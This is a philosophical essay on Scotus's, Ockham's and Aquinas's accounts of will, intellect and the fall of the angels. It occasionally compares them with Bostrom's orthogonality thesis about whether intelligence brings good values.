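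The comparison with heat only partly works. Heat always heats, so its nature explains the result, whereas the nature of the will would explain the opposite choice equally well. Scotus argues from experience that such a power exists, since a person who wills something finds that she could have refrained from willing it. Godfrey could reply that she has failed to notice what determined her choice.

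### The moment of choice

Scotus objected to Aquinas's account of freedom partly because he, like Olivi before him, wanted alternatives to be open at the very moment of choice. On Aquinas's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person can will different things because reason can take different views of what is good, one after another.

Scotus imagines a will that exists for a single instant and wills something in it. The will has no earlier moment in which to be undecided and no later one in which to change its mind. He thinks it could still will freely, and could even deserve reward. If so, its power to will otherwise must exist at the same instant as its act. Marenbon explains that, for Scotus, the power comes before the act in the order of causes, though not in time.

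On Scotus's view, a woman who is accepting a job has the power to refuse it at that moment. This does not mean that she can accept and refuse it together. Scotus explains the difference with an example about two bodies. Each could occupy a certain place now, but it does not follow that both could occupy it together.

The one-instant case clarifies what Scotus requires for freedom, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that choices are necessary, since they will deny that the short-lived will was free. Scotus's main purpose was theological. He held that God exists in something like a single unchanging instant, and he wanted to show that God could still have willed otherwise. He was also less radical than Olivi about human beings. Marenbon points out that Scotus accepted the ability to will one thing now and another later as an obvious basis for freedom, whereas Olivi did not.

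### Two causes of one choice

Scotus still thought that the will needs the intellect's help to choose. In his early Oxford lectures, he looked for a position between Godfrey's and Henry's, and held that intellect and will produce a choice together, as a mother and father each contribute something of their own to a child. Two men hauling a boat work together in a different way, because one could do the job alone if he were strong enough. The will could never choose alone, however strong it was, because it needs the intellect to present something to choose.

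For Scotus, understanding helps cause a choice, but the will is the principal cause and can withhold its contribution. Stephen Dumont argues that Scotus later moved closer to Henry of Ghent and treated the known object as only a precondition of willing. Other scholars doubt that Scotus changed his mind.

Scotus also denied that intellect and will are separate things. Alexander Broadie, in the Gifford Lectures' *Lecture 2*, says Scotus wanted to keep what was right in two opposing theories. Scotus read Henry as holding that the powers are only the mind's relations to its different acts, which preserves the unity of the mind. He read Aquinas as holding that they are distinct qualities of the mind, which explains how it can produce acts as different as understanding and willing. Scotus's compromise is a "formal" distinction, which holds between things that differ in what they are but cannot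 exist apart. Broadie accepts that Scotus was a voluntarist "of sorts", but thinks the usual account greatly underestimates the role Scotus gives the intellect in guiding us.

### Anselm's angel

Scotus took his account of what the will wants from Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk and archbishop. In *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm asked how an angel that God had made good could turn to evil. To answer this, he imagined God making an angel in stages.

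Suppose God first gives the angel only a will for happiness. It then wants to be happy and cannot want anything else, and the greater the happiness it can conceive of, the more it wants. Anselm says that such a will is neither just nor unjust, since the angel could not have willed differently. Now suppose God gives it only a will for justice. The angel wants whatever is right, but it again has no alternative, so it deserves no credit. Anselm concludes that God gave the angels both, so that they could want happiness and also keep that desire within the limits of justice.

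Anselm says in his later *De Concordia* that people cannot avoid willing their own advantage, but they can fail to will what is right and can lose justice altogether. According to *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher, 2024), Anselm believed that fallen angels and human beings lost justice and the ability to recover it, and that only Christ can restore justice to human beings.

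Scotus calls the two inclinations the affection for advantage (*affectio commodi*) and the affection for justice (*affectio iustitiae*), using "affection" to mean a standing inclination rather than a warm feeling. *The Affection for Justice and the Affection for Advantage* (2010) explains that, for Scotus, every act of will comes from one or the other.

The affection for advantage covers much more than greed. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2*, a summary of a book by the philosopher John Hare, describes it as an inclination towards our own happiness and perfection. A student who works at geometry to become wiser acts from this affection and does nothing wrong. The affection for justice is directed towards what is good in itself, whatever its relation to us. Scotus's example is a brave citizen who accepts death to save his city, even though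 he expects nothing after death.

Aristotle would say the citizen wants to act nobly and counts doing so as part of his own happiness. Scotus thinks the citizen cares more about the city than about his own nobility. According to the summary of Hare, nothing in Aristotle's account of motivation corresponds to the affection for justice. This helps explain why, as *Early Modern Scotists and Eudaimonism* (2019) observes, scholars often see the two affections as one of Scotus's key departures from Aquinas and from eudaimonism, the tradition that bases ethics on happiness.

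Schumacher argues that much of the theory did not come from Anselm. In the 1230s John of La Rochelle, a Franciscan at Paris, distinguished a natural will, which inclines towards goods such as survival and understanding, from a rational will, which no good except God determines. He credited the idea to the eighth-century theologian John of Damascus, whom Schumacher thinks he misread. On her account, Scotus's innovation was to attribute a Franciscan theory to Anselm.

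### An intelligent being with one desire

In the *Ordinatio*, book II, distinction 6, question 2, Scotus returns to Anselm's imaginary angel and supposes that it has an excellent intellect and an affection for advantage, but no affection for justice. Its appetite would then follow its understanding, as sight is drawn to the best thing in view. It would seek its own good as strongly as it could, and it could not refrain from wanting that good or want it any less, because it would have nothing to restrain itself with. For the same reason, it could not sin.

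Suppose this angel could become slightly happier by taking something another creature needs. It knows exactly how much the other creature will suffer, and it takes the thing anyway. The angel has made no mistake in its reasoning, and Scotus would not call the act a sin either, because the angel could not have acted otherwise.

More intelligence would make the angel better at finding its own good, which might sometimes improve its conduct. A far-sighted angel will keep its promises if doing so benefits it in the long run. If its greatest happiness lies in God, as Scotus believed, it will want God, but for its own benefit. How well other creatures fare will depend on how closely their interests match the angel's, and greater intelligence cannot guarantee that match.

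This is close to Bostrom's picture of a powerful agent with a fixed goal, but the angel's goal is its own perfection, which is very different from making paperclips. Scotus, following Anselm, also treats the angel as a fiction, so he is not claiming that God could create one. His example therefore does not establish the orthogonality thesis, but it does show that he saw nothing in understanding itself that would make an agent care about anyone else.

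Scotus also uses the angel to object to Aquinas. He argues that if the will were only an intellectual appetite, as Aquinas says, we would all be like this angel. This argument seems too quick, since Aquinas's agent can turn down a profitable theft by considering what is bad about it. The objection works better against Godfrey's stricter intellectualism. But Scotus does show that Aquinas has trouble explaining how a person could limit the desire for happiness itself, and not only the pursuit of some particular thing that might bring it.

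### How a will restrains itself

Scotus holds that the will, because it is free, "can hold itself back in eliciting an act". In the passage that Schumacher quotes, Scotus says it can do this either by not following the inclination at all or by following it less intensely.

Scotus thinks that even the desire for happiness, which is good, can go wrong if a person wants happiness too intensely, too soon or without having earned it. For example, a man who expects to inherit his uncle's house might want it more than he wants his uncle to live, want it now, or want it without giving his uncle the help he promised in return. If he restrains himself, he can still like the house, but he accepts it on the terms that justice sets and would give it up if those terms required it.

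The affection for justice makes this restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Even if the man sees clearly that the house would benefit him and that hurrying his uncle's death would be wrong, he can follow either inclination. Scotus can therefore explain the wrong choice without the misjudgement that Aquinas finds in people who knowingly do wrong for gain. He can allow that the man's thinking often becomes distorted too, but correcting it would leave the man just as free to choose badly.

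### Refraining from happiness

Elsewhere in the *Ordinatio* (I/D1/Q4), Scotus asks whether the will must enjoy its ultimate end once the intellect has grasped it. He begins with an argument that it must, based on the Persian philosopher Avicenna's remark that delight is the union of one thing with another that suits it. According to this argument, the ultimate end always suits the will, so the will must delight in it whenever the two are united.

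Scotus rejects this conclusion. Aquinas had allowed that people can avoid willing happiness by not thinking about it, but Scotus argues that they can also refrain from willing it while they have it in mind. If the will had to embrace happiness whenever the intellect presented it, he reasons, the will would also have to keep the intellect thinking about happiness as far as it could, just as a falling stone would push obstacles out of its way if it were able to. But people let their thoughts drift from happiness to other things without any struggle.

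Scotus does set a limit on what the will can do. Not willing something is different from willing against it. A person can refrain from willing happiness, but she cannot reject it or will to be miserable. To reject something, she must find something bad in it, and happiness contains nothing bad. Likewise, she cannot will misery because it contains nothing to want. Ockham later denied that the will has this limit.

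Scotus can say that someone who wishes he had never been born wants his suffering to end and is not rejecting happiness. This is a reasonable account of most such wishes, but it less clearly covers a person who thinks he deserves to suffer and wants the punishment. Scotus could answer that this man wants justice and accepts misery for its sake, because he holds that the will has a desire for justice as well as a desire for advantage.

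Scotus therefore gives a mixed answer to the question of whether intelligence leads agents to revise their final goals. No one, however intelligent, can replace the natural inclination to happiness with its opposite. But this inclination does not determine what a person wills, so she can disregard happiness and act for the sake of something else, and she keeps this ability whatever she learns about happiness.

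### Which moral laws God could change

Most of this concerns motivation, but Scotus also had views about what a good reasoner could discover. In distinction 37 of book III of the *Ordinatio*, he asks whether all the Ten Commandments belong to the natural law. In the Bible, God tells Abraham to kill his son and allows the Israelites to carry off the Egyptians' valuables. If God can lift the commandments against killing and stealing, they can't be necessary truths.

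Scotus thought that God could not change some moral truths, and these make up natural law in the strict sense. They are true because of the meanings of their terms, or they follow from truths that are. Commandments about God himself are the best candidates. The meaning of the word "God" implies that if God exists, nothing else deserves worship as God.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Scotus has doubts even here. A duty to worship on Saturday does not follow from any definition, and Christians worship on Sunday. It is not even self-evident that people must worship at some time. The entry concludes that only prohibitions are left, such as those against hating God and treating him with irreverence.

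The commandments about other people are "highly consonant" with these principles but do not follow from them. Scotus gives property as an example. The principle that people should live together peacefully does not strictly entail that they should own things separately, since they might share everything in peace. But private property fits the principle very well, given how people tend to quarrel.

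On the encyclopedia's reading, God may have had some reasons for choosing these commandments, but none that fully explthe choice. He could have obliged people to honour their cousins as well as their parents, or neither. A perfect reasoner could therefore prove from definitions that nobody should hate God, but not that nobody should steal.

Scholars disagree about whether such a reasoner could discover the rule against stealing in some other way. According to the critical reply *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself*, Thomas Williams argues that Scotus thinks natural reason cannot know moral truths without revelation or some immediate moral intuition. Broadie thinks that Scotus ties morality firmly to right reason, and that people can learn how to behave either by reading the Bible or by thinking. The property example gives Broadie some support, because anyone who knows how people live together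 can see why the rule fits, even if they can't prove it. If he is right, intelligence might bring a good deal of moral knowledge, but it would not supply the motive to act on it, which for Scotus comes from the will.

### Whether every will desires justice

How much Scotus's theory implies about intelligence and values depends on the origin and nature of the affection for justice. For Anselm, justice is a gift that a creature can throw away. In *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, Dowd roughly equates Anselm's two affections with egoistic and moral motivation, and says that Scotus kept the terms but changed the account of them.

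One reason for disagreement is that Scotus uses "justice" for three things. God can infuse justice by grace, people can acquire it through practice, and the will has an innate justice, which Scotus identifies with its freedom. He also believed that the first human beings had a special gift of original justice. This gift guaranteed harmony between the powers of the soul, according to *John Duns Scotus on Human Beings in the State of Innocence* (Dezza, 2020). A reader who identifies the affection for justice with infused or original justice will conclude that a will can exist without it.

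The texts mostly support the view that the affection for justice is innate. In the *Ordinatio*, Scotus says that the two affections are the same will, considered as an intellectual appetite and as free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the historian Peter King, says that Scotus moved further from Anselm in each of his three discussions of the fall of the angels. In the last, in the *Reportatio*, he denies that the affections are distinct from the will, "as if they were something added over and above it". The encyclopedia concludes that he had by then kept only the names of Anselm's affections.

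It is unclear whether innate justice pulls the will towards anything. Hare describes an inclination towards what is good in itself, which would give every free agent some moral motivation. But if "affection for justice" is only another name for freedom, as the encyclopedia says of the *Reportatio*, it may be no more than an ability not to pursue one's own advantage. The example of the brave citizen suggests that Scotus meant more than this, because refusing to put himself first would not by itself give the citizen a reason to die for his city.

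If the affection for justice is a gift that a will can lack, a highly intelligent agent could understand justice perfectly without desiring it. Scotus's imaginary angel would then resemble some real minds, and intelligence alone would not bring good values.

The claim that greater intelligence brings better values looks more promising if every will has an innate desire for justice. Scotus thought that every creature with an intellect also has a will, so anything intelligent in his sense would have at least one motive that does not serve its own interests. With greater understanding, it could see more of what justice requires. But it could always decline to act on that motive. And Scotus, like Aquinas, offers no reason to think that a machine must have this kind of intellect to plan well.

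If the affection for justice is only freedom, an intelligent agent with a will could restrain its self-interest, but nothing in its nature would incline it to do so for the sake of others. Its intelligence would then give us even less reason to expect it to have good values.

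## Ockham on whether the will can reject a good it recognises

Scotus thought that a person who is thinking of happiness can refrain from willing it but cannot reject it. But Ockham held that the will can reject happiness, or anything else the intellect presents as good, and can choose what the intellect judges to be bad.

### Freedom of indifference

Ockham defines freedom as a power to cause or not cause the same effect "without there being any diversity elsewhere outside that power" (translated by Kilcullen in *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*). Historians call this the "freedom of indifference". On this view, a woman deciding whether to visit her father in hospital could go or not go, even if everything else, including her beliefs and feelings, stayed exactly the same.

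Ockham gives the will three options. It can will a thing, reject it by willing against it, or produce no act about it. The woman might decide to visit her father, decide not to, or let the afternoon go by without deciding.

Later philosophers mocked the freedom of indifference with the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. Braekman's *Ockham et la possibilité de vouloir le mal sub ratione mali* treats the donkey as a caricature of the theory, because the will Ockham describes is indifferent even when the reasons clearly favour one option. For Ockham, understanding is necessary for a choice and influences it, but the will is the main cause and can go against whatever reason prescribes.

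It is less clear whether Ockham thinks the will has any natural inclination. In one passage he says that the will is no more naturally inclined to any of its acts than to the opposite act. He infers that nothing can move it by force, since force means moving something against its natural inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless reads him as accepting that people have a built-in tendency towards their ultimate good, but denying that it restricts what they choose.

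Ockham also disagreed with Scotus about when the will can use its power to will otherwise. Scotus thought that this power exists at the instant of willing. Ockham, as Kilcullen reads him, thought that using it requires time to pass, and that a person can choose something now and its opposite a moment later, even if nothing else has changed.

Ockham allows that one choice can constrain another, but only while the first one lasts. For example, a man who is determined to recover, and believes that only an operation will save him, cannot also reject the operation, but he can give up his determination to recover. Habits incline him towards some choices but do not force him to make them.

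### The appeal to experience

Ockham admits in his *Quodlibets*, a collection of disputed questions, that no argument can prove the will is free in this way. He thinks people know it from experience, because they find that however strongly reason recommends something, they can will it, not will it, or reject it.

Most people would recognise the experience Ockham describes. A man may be fully convinced that he should phone his sister and still not phone her. But Ockham's definition requires that the man could have done otherwise with everything outside his will unchanged, and he cannot check that by introspection. A slight reluctance he failed to notice might have made the difference. The experience therefore seems to be good evidence that people can act against their stated judgement, but much weaker evidence that nothing else determined what they did.

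### Rejecting happiness

In his *Ordinatio*, a commentary with the same title as Scotus's main work, Ockham concludes that the will can will its ultimate end, not will it, or reject it. He says this is true whether the intellect presents that end in general, as happiness of any kind, or in particular, as the enjoyment of God.

In one argument, Ockham claims that the will can reject anything the intellect can judge should be rejected, including happiness. A man who has been dissatisfied after every success might conclude that nothing could ever satisfy him completely, and that he should therefore stop wanting complete happiness. His will can act on that judgment. The argument requires only that the intellect can be mistaken, not that the will can go against the intellect's judgment. Aquinas could reply that the man has given up pursuing happiness without rejecting it, and would gladly accept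 it if someone showed him it was possible.

Ockham also argues that a person can will not to be happy because he can will not to exist. He holds that someone who effectively wills one thing can also will whatever he knows will follow from it, and a person can know that he will not be happy if he does not exist. As evidence that people do will not to exist, Ockham points to those who have killed themselves or exposed themselves to death, including believers who thought they could reach heaven.

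Scotus's explanation, that such people want their suffering to end, probably fits most of these cases. Knowing that something will follow is also different from wanting it. A patient who takes a strong painkiller knows it will make her drowsy, but she usually doesn't take it for that reason. Ockham claims only that she *could* will the drowsiness too, which seems right. An opponent who thinks nobody can will unhappiness will say that unhappiness is an exception to Ockham's rule.

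Ockham argues that people can reject happiness in particular. He describes a believer who commits a sin even though he thinks it will keep him out of heaven and bring eternal punishment, and infers that this man rejects the happiness of heaven. This may not follow, since people often choose something that rules out a greater good without rejecting that good. A student who goes out the night before an exam, for example, has not necessarily rejected passing it.

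Ockham thought that the will could reject God even while seeing him clearly, whereas Aquinas thought that the sight of God was enough to hold the will for ever. Ockham did accept that the blessed in heaven cannot sin, but according to Hagedorn, in *Heavenly “Freedom” in Fourteenth-Century Voluntarism*, he attributed this to what God does to their wills. God alone causes their love for him, and Ockham suggests that this love may be incompatible with any sinful act. Alternatively, God may withhold the cooperation that every created cause needs to produce its effect. Ockham admits that on either account the blessed are not free, in the strict sense, to love or hate God.

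### Willing what one judges to be bad

Ockham's main argument that people can will what they judge to be bad appears in his *Quaestiones variae*, another set of disputed questions. His example is the worship of foreign gods, which he regarded as a mortal sin. Suppose a woman judges, correctly, that such worship is bad:

1. Either she can will it or she cannot.
2. If she can, then people can will something that is bad both in fact and in their own judgement.
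3. If she cannot, then she can never sin by choosing it, because the sin would consist in willing what right reason tells her is bad.
4. In that case she also deserves no credit for refusing, since under the laws that God has laid down, people can earn merit only where they could also have sinned.
5. Ockham thinks it absurd to deny that she can deserve credit or blame here, so she must be able to will the worship.

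The argument assumes that people are responsible for what they do, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Its conclusion is also fairly modest. Aquinas agreed that people knowingly do wrong, though he thought that they misjudge what they gain by it. Ockham's account does not require this misjudgement, so the woman could weigh everything correctly and still choose the worship.

Ockham even traces wrongdoing from ignorance back to choices of this kind, so that, as Braekman puts it, a sin of ignorance begins as a sin of malice. He does not blame a person who took reasonable care to find out the truth and still got it wrong. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she knowingly neglected to find out something she was obliged to know.

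### Whether some good is always in view

An intellectualist will say that the woman must have seen something good in the worship. She may have wanted her neighbours' approval or liked the music. Ockham answers that "good" has two senses. It can mean what is honourable (morally right), useful or pleasant, or it can mean whatever someone wants or could want.

Ockham accepts that people can will only what is good in the second sense, but this is trivially true. Braekman compares it to saying that the eye can see only what is visible. Ockham says the claim is false in the first sense, because the will can want something that neither is good nor appears good.

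How radical Ockham's answer is depends on which kinds of good he means to exclude. On Braekman's reading, he is mainly talking about moral good and does not deny that a wrongdoer usually finds the act pleasant. In that case, he and Aquinas could describe the woman's motives in much the same way, but would disagree about whether to call them "good". But Ockham's first sense of "good" explicitly includes the useful and the pleasant. Taken literally, his claim is that a person could want something that seems to her neither right nor useful nor pleasant, like Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud.

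The argument about foreign gods does not establish this stronger claim, because the woman could sin by choosing the worship for its music. The claim has to rest on Ockham's general view of the will, and on an experience that few people would report. Ockham does say that the will always acts for an end, either one that reason recommends or one that the will freely sets for itself. So the man with the mud is pursuing something, though Ockham cannot make the man's choice easier to understand.

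### What right reason does

Reason still has an essential place in Ockham's ethics. He calls the intellect's correct judgement about what to do "right reason", and holds that people can build a science of morals from self-evident principles and experience. One of these principles is that people should help anyone who would otherwise die of need. Pagans can know such things as well as Christians can.

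Ockham holds that only acts of will are good or bad in themselves, and that outward behaviour gets its moral worth from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who walk to church. One goes to worship God and deserves praise, while the other goes to gossip with his neighbours and does not.

*On the Connection of the Virtues* describes five stages of virtue. At the first, a person wills to do something because right reason requires it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation does what reason requires but has not reached this stage. At the second, the person would keep to what right reason requires even if she would die for it. At the third, she does it only because right reason requires it, and at the fourth, she does it precisely out of love for God. The fifth adds extraordinary heroism, and a person can reach it from the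 third without passing through the fourth.

Ockham holds that virtue requires knowing what right reason demands, but he denies that this knowledge could produce the virtuous act without the will's free contribution. In a passage quoted in *Safeguarding Free Will* (Fedriga and Michałowska, 2022), he argues that if the act followed necessarily from right reason, the intellect's judgement would be primarily virtuous rather than the act of will, which he had already argued is impossible. He also thought that a will determined by reason in this way would be no freer than the sense appetite.

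Ockham's treatment of honest mistakes further separates the will from the intellect. Suppose a woman carefully checks a beggar's story and wrongly concludes that he will starve unless she helps him. If she helps him because she believes that reason requires it, Ockham says that her will is good, despite her error. If she refuses, she does wrong, even though the man didn't need her money. A more intelligent woman might have seen through the story, but that would not have made her will any better. Greater intelligence does not make people want to follow reason, though it can help those who want to follow it do so more accurately.

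### If God commanded hatred

Ockham held that hating God could be a right act if God commanded it. He made similar claims about theft and adultery, adding that people should not then call the acts by those names, because the names imply that the acts are forbidden. In his view, the Israelites who took the Egyptians' valuables were not stealing, because God had commanded it. More generally, he held that an act is sinful because the person was obliged to do otherwise, not because of anything about the act itself.

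A later discussion, in *Quodlibet* III, question 14, complicates the claim about hatred. Suppose God orders a scholar not to love him for a while, so that she can give her whole attention to her studies. Ockham sees no contradiction in this order. But he also thinks that to love God above all things is to love whatever God wants people to love. If the scholar loves God above all things, she will want to do what he commands, which is not to love him. By loving him this way, she would both fulfil his command and break it.

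Ockham concludes that the scholar cannot love God above all things in this situation, though she could still love him in a simpler, natural way. This does not clearly contradict his earlier view. God could still give the order, and she could still stop loving him, perhaps for fear of what would happen if she didn't. But she could not obey out of the love that Ockham regarded as the one intrinsically virtuous act. So even on Ockham's view, the will cannot carry out a contradiction.

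### Command, reason or both

Scholars disagree about the ultimate basis of Ockham's ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a divine command theory. Kwasniewski (2004), in *William of Ockham and the Metaphysical Roots of Natural Law*, is openly hostile to Ockham and finds the evidence for an extreme theological voluntarism hard to explain away. He notes that Ockham's philosophical and theological works contain no explicit treatment of natural law, although his predecessors had given it much attention.

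Kilcullen thinks Ockham did have a natural law theory. On his reading, some moral principles do not depend on any command, including the principle that people should love and obey God. A command from God can override other moral rules because right reason requires people always to obey him, but this does not mean that the other rules hold only because God commanded them. Similarly, a ship's captain may be able to cancel any standing order in an emergency without having written them.

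Some readings fall in between. On Braekman's reading, morality is founded on God's will, and right reason is a means by which people learn what God wills. *Natural Law and Moral Omnipotence* (2006) accepts that Ockham's academic writings contain both a divine command ethics and a demonstrative science of morals, and tries to build a framework that fits both.

Kilcullen's reading has the clear advantage of explaining why God's commands bind people. A command creates a duty only for someone who already has a reason to obey. If the only reason to obey God were that God had commanded obedience, the same question would arise about that command. Ockham therefore needs at least one principle that does not come from a command, and he seems to provide one. But this principle gives God's commands authority over all other principles, so the command reading is right that those commands are the final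 authority. Ockham's ethics seems to rest both on reason, which explains why people must obey God's commands, and on the commands themselves, which settle much of what people must do.

The dispute affects how much a good reasoner could find out about morality without revelation, but not whether that knowledge would motivate her. Ockham thinks that she can knowingly refuse to do her duty, whether she learns it from Scripture or works it out for herself.

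### An open will and a fixed goal

Of the three thinkers, Ockham separates knowledge from choice most fully and allows the widest range of final goals. Braekman and Fedriga quote the historian Calvin Normore, who says that Ockham's free agent can set up any object as its end. On this view, a woman could make counting paperclips her final goal without mistaking it for her complete good. Aquinas would have to say she had made that mistake.

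This sounds much like the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's thesis is about the range of agents that could exist, each with its own goal. Ockham describes a single agent who can drop one goal for another. She can stop willing a goal at any time, whereas the paperclip maximiser has reason to protect its goal.

Ockham's theory therefore gives no reason to expect an intelligent agent to keep a goal, whether good or bad. Suppose the port has a human director who has decided to clear the village. She could drop the plan a moment later without having learned anything new about the villagers, and she could just as easily reverse a decision to spare them.

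## The fallen angels as a test of high intelligence with bad will

If the port director knows exactly what the villagers will lose and still clears the village, a critic of Ockham can always look for a hidden cause, such as tiredness, ambition or an old habit of ignoring poor people. Medieval theologians could not use any of these explanations for the angels who rebelled against God.

### Why theologians used angels

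Most theologians took the story from Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. As Hoffmann summarises it, God created all the angels good, and they stayed good for at least a short time. They did not yet see God directly, but they were not unhappy. Then they made their first free choice. Some turned to God in love, and he made them unable to sin. Others followed Lucifer, the highest of them, into pride and envy, and could never again will what is good.

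On Aquinas's view, only intellect and will can explain the fallen angels' sin. Angels have no bodies and therefore no passions, and these angels had no bad habits because they had never sinned before. They also could not have made a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. *Aquinas on the Fixity of the Will after Death* explains that angels' concepts are innate and that they grasp premises and conclusions together in a single act.

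Aristotle had explained wrongdoing by ignorance, passion or bad character. According to Hoffmann, Aristotle would have found it absurd that a purely intellectual being could do wrong. Such beings were nevertheless a substantial topic in the thirteenth century, and more than a sixth of the 219 propositions that Tempier condemned in 1277 concerned angels or the "intelligences" that philosophers discussed in their place.

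The case is useful even to readers who don't believe in angels. Hoffmann separates the question of whether angels fell, which theologians answered from revelation, from the question of whether such a fall is possible, which they could investigate by reason. He compares the case to a modern thought experiment. The theologians, however, were certain the fall had happened, so they had to reject any theory that made it impossible. Someone without that belief could keep the theory and say that such a mind would never choose badly. The case therefore shows what each theory must assume to make a bad will compatible with an excellent intellect, but it can't prove that the two are compatible.

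### Aquinas on wanting a good thing without its rule

Aquinas states the difficulty himself in *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, a question in the *Summa*. A being desires only what is good or seems good. The angels made no errors before they sinned, so whatever seemed good to them was good. Nobody sins by desiring what is truly good, so it seems the angels could not have sinned.

His answer runs as follows:

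1. To sin is to depart from the rule that an act ought to follow. If an engraver's hand were itself the rule for engraving, he could never engrave badly. God's will is its own rule, but every creature has to follow a rule outside itself and can therefore depart from it.
2. One way to sin is to choose something bad, such as adultery. This always involves ignorance or error about the particular act, which comes from passion or habit, so the angels could not have sinned like this.
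3. Another way is to choose something good without following the rule for it. Aquinas's example is a person who prays but disregards the order that the Church has laid down. This requires no ignorance, only a failure to consider something that the person ought to consider.
4. The angel sinned like the person who prays wrongly. It sought its own good and did not bring God's rule to bear on its choice.

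Suppose a gifted junior surgeon sees how to save a patient and operates at once, without consulting the senior surgeon whose approval the hospital requires. The operation is worth doing and she does it well, but she treats the decision as hers alone.

According to tradition, Lucifer wanted to be God's equal. Aquinas thinks this cannot be literally true, because the angel knew that it was impossible. Even if it had been possible, Aquinas argues, Lucifer would have had to stop being an angel, and nothing wants to become something higher if it would cease to exist in the process, just as a donkey does not want to be a horse. In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Malo* he concludes that the devil wanted the complete happiness for which God had created him, but wanted to reach it by his own natural power and not through God's grace.

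The angels who joined Lucifer may have made a similar choice indirectly. In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas compares the ranks of angels to an army. A soldier serves both a general and a king, and usually serves the king by obeying the general. If the general rebels, a soldier who keeps obeying him has a bad will.

In his earlier *Sentences* commentary, in a passage translated in *On Fallen Angels*, Aquinas said that something may be right to choose given one feature of a situation but not given all of them, "and so there can be error in the choices of angels". A few years later, in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he denied that the angel judged anything to be good that was not, and said only that it failed to consider a higher good. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* treats the later account as a more guarded statement of the same solution.

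That seems right about the basic idea, since in both versions the angel leaves something out. But the change affects what would have helped the angel. More information might prevent an error, but an angel that fails to consider a rule it already knows does not need more information.

### Whether not attending is already a fault

Something must explain why the surgeon did not think of her senior colleague. If she forgot the rule, the fault lies in her thinking, and it is harder to blame her. It is also hard to see how an angel could forget anything relevant. But if the surgeon pushed the thought away because she was determined to operate, her will went wrong before her thinking did, as the voluntarists believed.

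In *The Will as the Cause of Evil*, a chapter of his book on the rebel angels, Hoffmann (2020) answers on Aquinas's behalf that a brief, blameless deficiency comes first and becomes blameworthy at the moment of the bad choice. Elsewhere in *De malo*, Aquinas illustrates the idea with a carpenter, who does nothing wrong by not holding his ruler all day and is at fault only when he cuts the wood without it. Likewise, the surgeon did nothing wrong by not thinking about hospital rules over breakfast, but was at fault once she started to operate without considering them.

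This answers the objection that the angel must already have been bad to do something bad. Before the choice, the angel was only not thinking about the relevant rule, which was not a fault because nobody is obliged to think about every rule at every moment.

It does not explain why this angel went ahead while others stopped to consider the rule. Aquinas's reply, according to Hoffmann's *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall* (2020), is that an angel's will, rather than its knowledge, determines how it uses what it knows. Godfrey of Fontaines held that the known object causes the choice, and Hoffmann thinks Godfrey never explained how the angels could then have controlled their choice. In an earlier article, *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, Hoffmann says that all the angels acted for reasons, but that why some acted for an inadequate reason "cannot be fully explained".

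Aquinas thus keeps the angels' freedom, but he has to give up some of what people expect from intellectualism. If one angel can use its knowledge well and another can use the same knowledge badly, intelligence does not explain the difference. Aquinas can still say that something was missing from the bad angel's thinking when it chose, but instruction would not have supplied it, because the angel already had the knowledge and was not using it.

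Aquinas complicates this case in *De malo* by saying that, before they sinned, the angels could not have been confused but could have lacked knowledge of matters concerning grace. Since the devil's sin was to do without grace, it could look like an honest mistake. To blame him, Aquinas has to suppose that he knew enough about grace to have taken it into account.

### Scotus and Ockham on a fault that begins in the will

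Scotus does not need a gap in the angel's thinking. Hoffmann reports that, for Scotus, the will is so free that it can do evil even when there is nothing wrong with it beforehand. His account of Lucifer's fall has roughly these steps:

1. Lucifer loved himself too much. This was the kind of love a person has for a friend, when they wish the friend well for the friend's own sake, but he directed it at himself.
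2. Because he loved himself in this way, he wanted happiness for himself immoderately.
3. He could have kept both within bounds, because his will also had the affection for justice, but he did not.

The third step is what makes this a sin, since Anselm's imaginary angel with a single affection had no means of holding back.

According to Moral Apologetics, Scotus distinguishes between loving God apart from any relation to oneself, loving union with God, and loving the satisfaction that the union brings. Lucifer began by loving union with God, which is good, but came to love it too much, as an advantage to himself. Similarly, a man who enjoys his wife's company may gradually come to care more about having it than about her. Scotus thought Lucifer's excessive love was closer to lust than to pride in the strict sense.

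Aquinas's angel and Scotus's angel want almost the same thing, their own happiness in the wrong way. But Aquinas holds that the angel cannot have been considering the rule as it should when it chose, while Scotus holds that it could have been. In *Voluntarist and Intermediary Accounts of the Angelic Fall* (2020), Hoffmann finds that the voluntarists and the intermediary thinkers agreed that the angels' willing went wrong before their thinking did. They could therefore accept that a demon's thinking is now full of excuses, while denying that the excuses came before the bad willing.

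Ockham separates intellect and will further. Hoffmann's *Refinements and Radicalizations* (2020) says that both he and Scotus made the will more independent of the known good than earlier thinkers had. On Ockham's general theory, an angel could judge correctly that God is the greatest good, keep this fully in mind, foresee the punishment and reject God anyway. It could do this without any error in its thinking and without first loving itself too much.

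Ockham's theory makes it easy to accept that the angels could fall, but it explains less than Scotus's account, which at least describes what tempted Lucifer. Ockham's theory would fit equally well if Lucifer had stayed loyal and all the other angels had rebelled.

The case also tests whether someone can do wrong clear-eyed, with both the evil of the act and its harm to himself in mind. Aquinas's angel does not, since it is not considering the rule. Ockham's theory allows an angel that does. Scotus's angel can know perfectly well that its act is wrong, but it is less clear that it has the harm to itself in mind, since it wants its own happiness so much and is about to lose it.

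Someone can knowingly do wrong without loving evil for its own sake. As Hoffmann puts it in Catholic University of America's *What Can Angels Teach Us About Free Will*, even Lucifer "wants something good from it".

### What demons know and why they do not change

The fall did not make the demons stupid. Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of knowledge in *The Punishment Of The Demons*:

- **Natural knowledge.** The demons kept all of this. An angel has no parts, so God cannot punish it by taking away some of its natural powers, as a court might punish a man by cutting off his hand.
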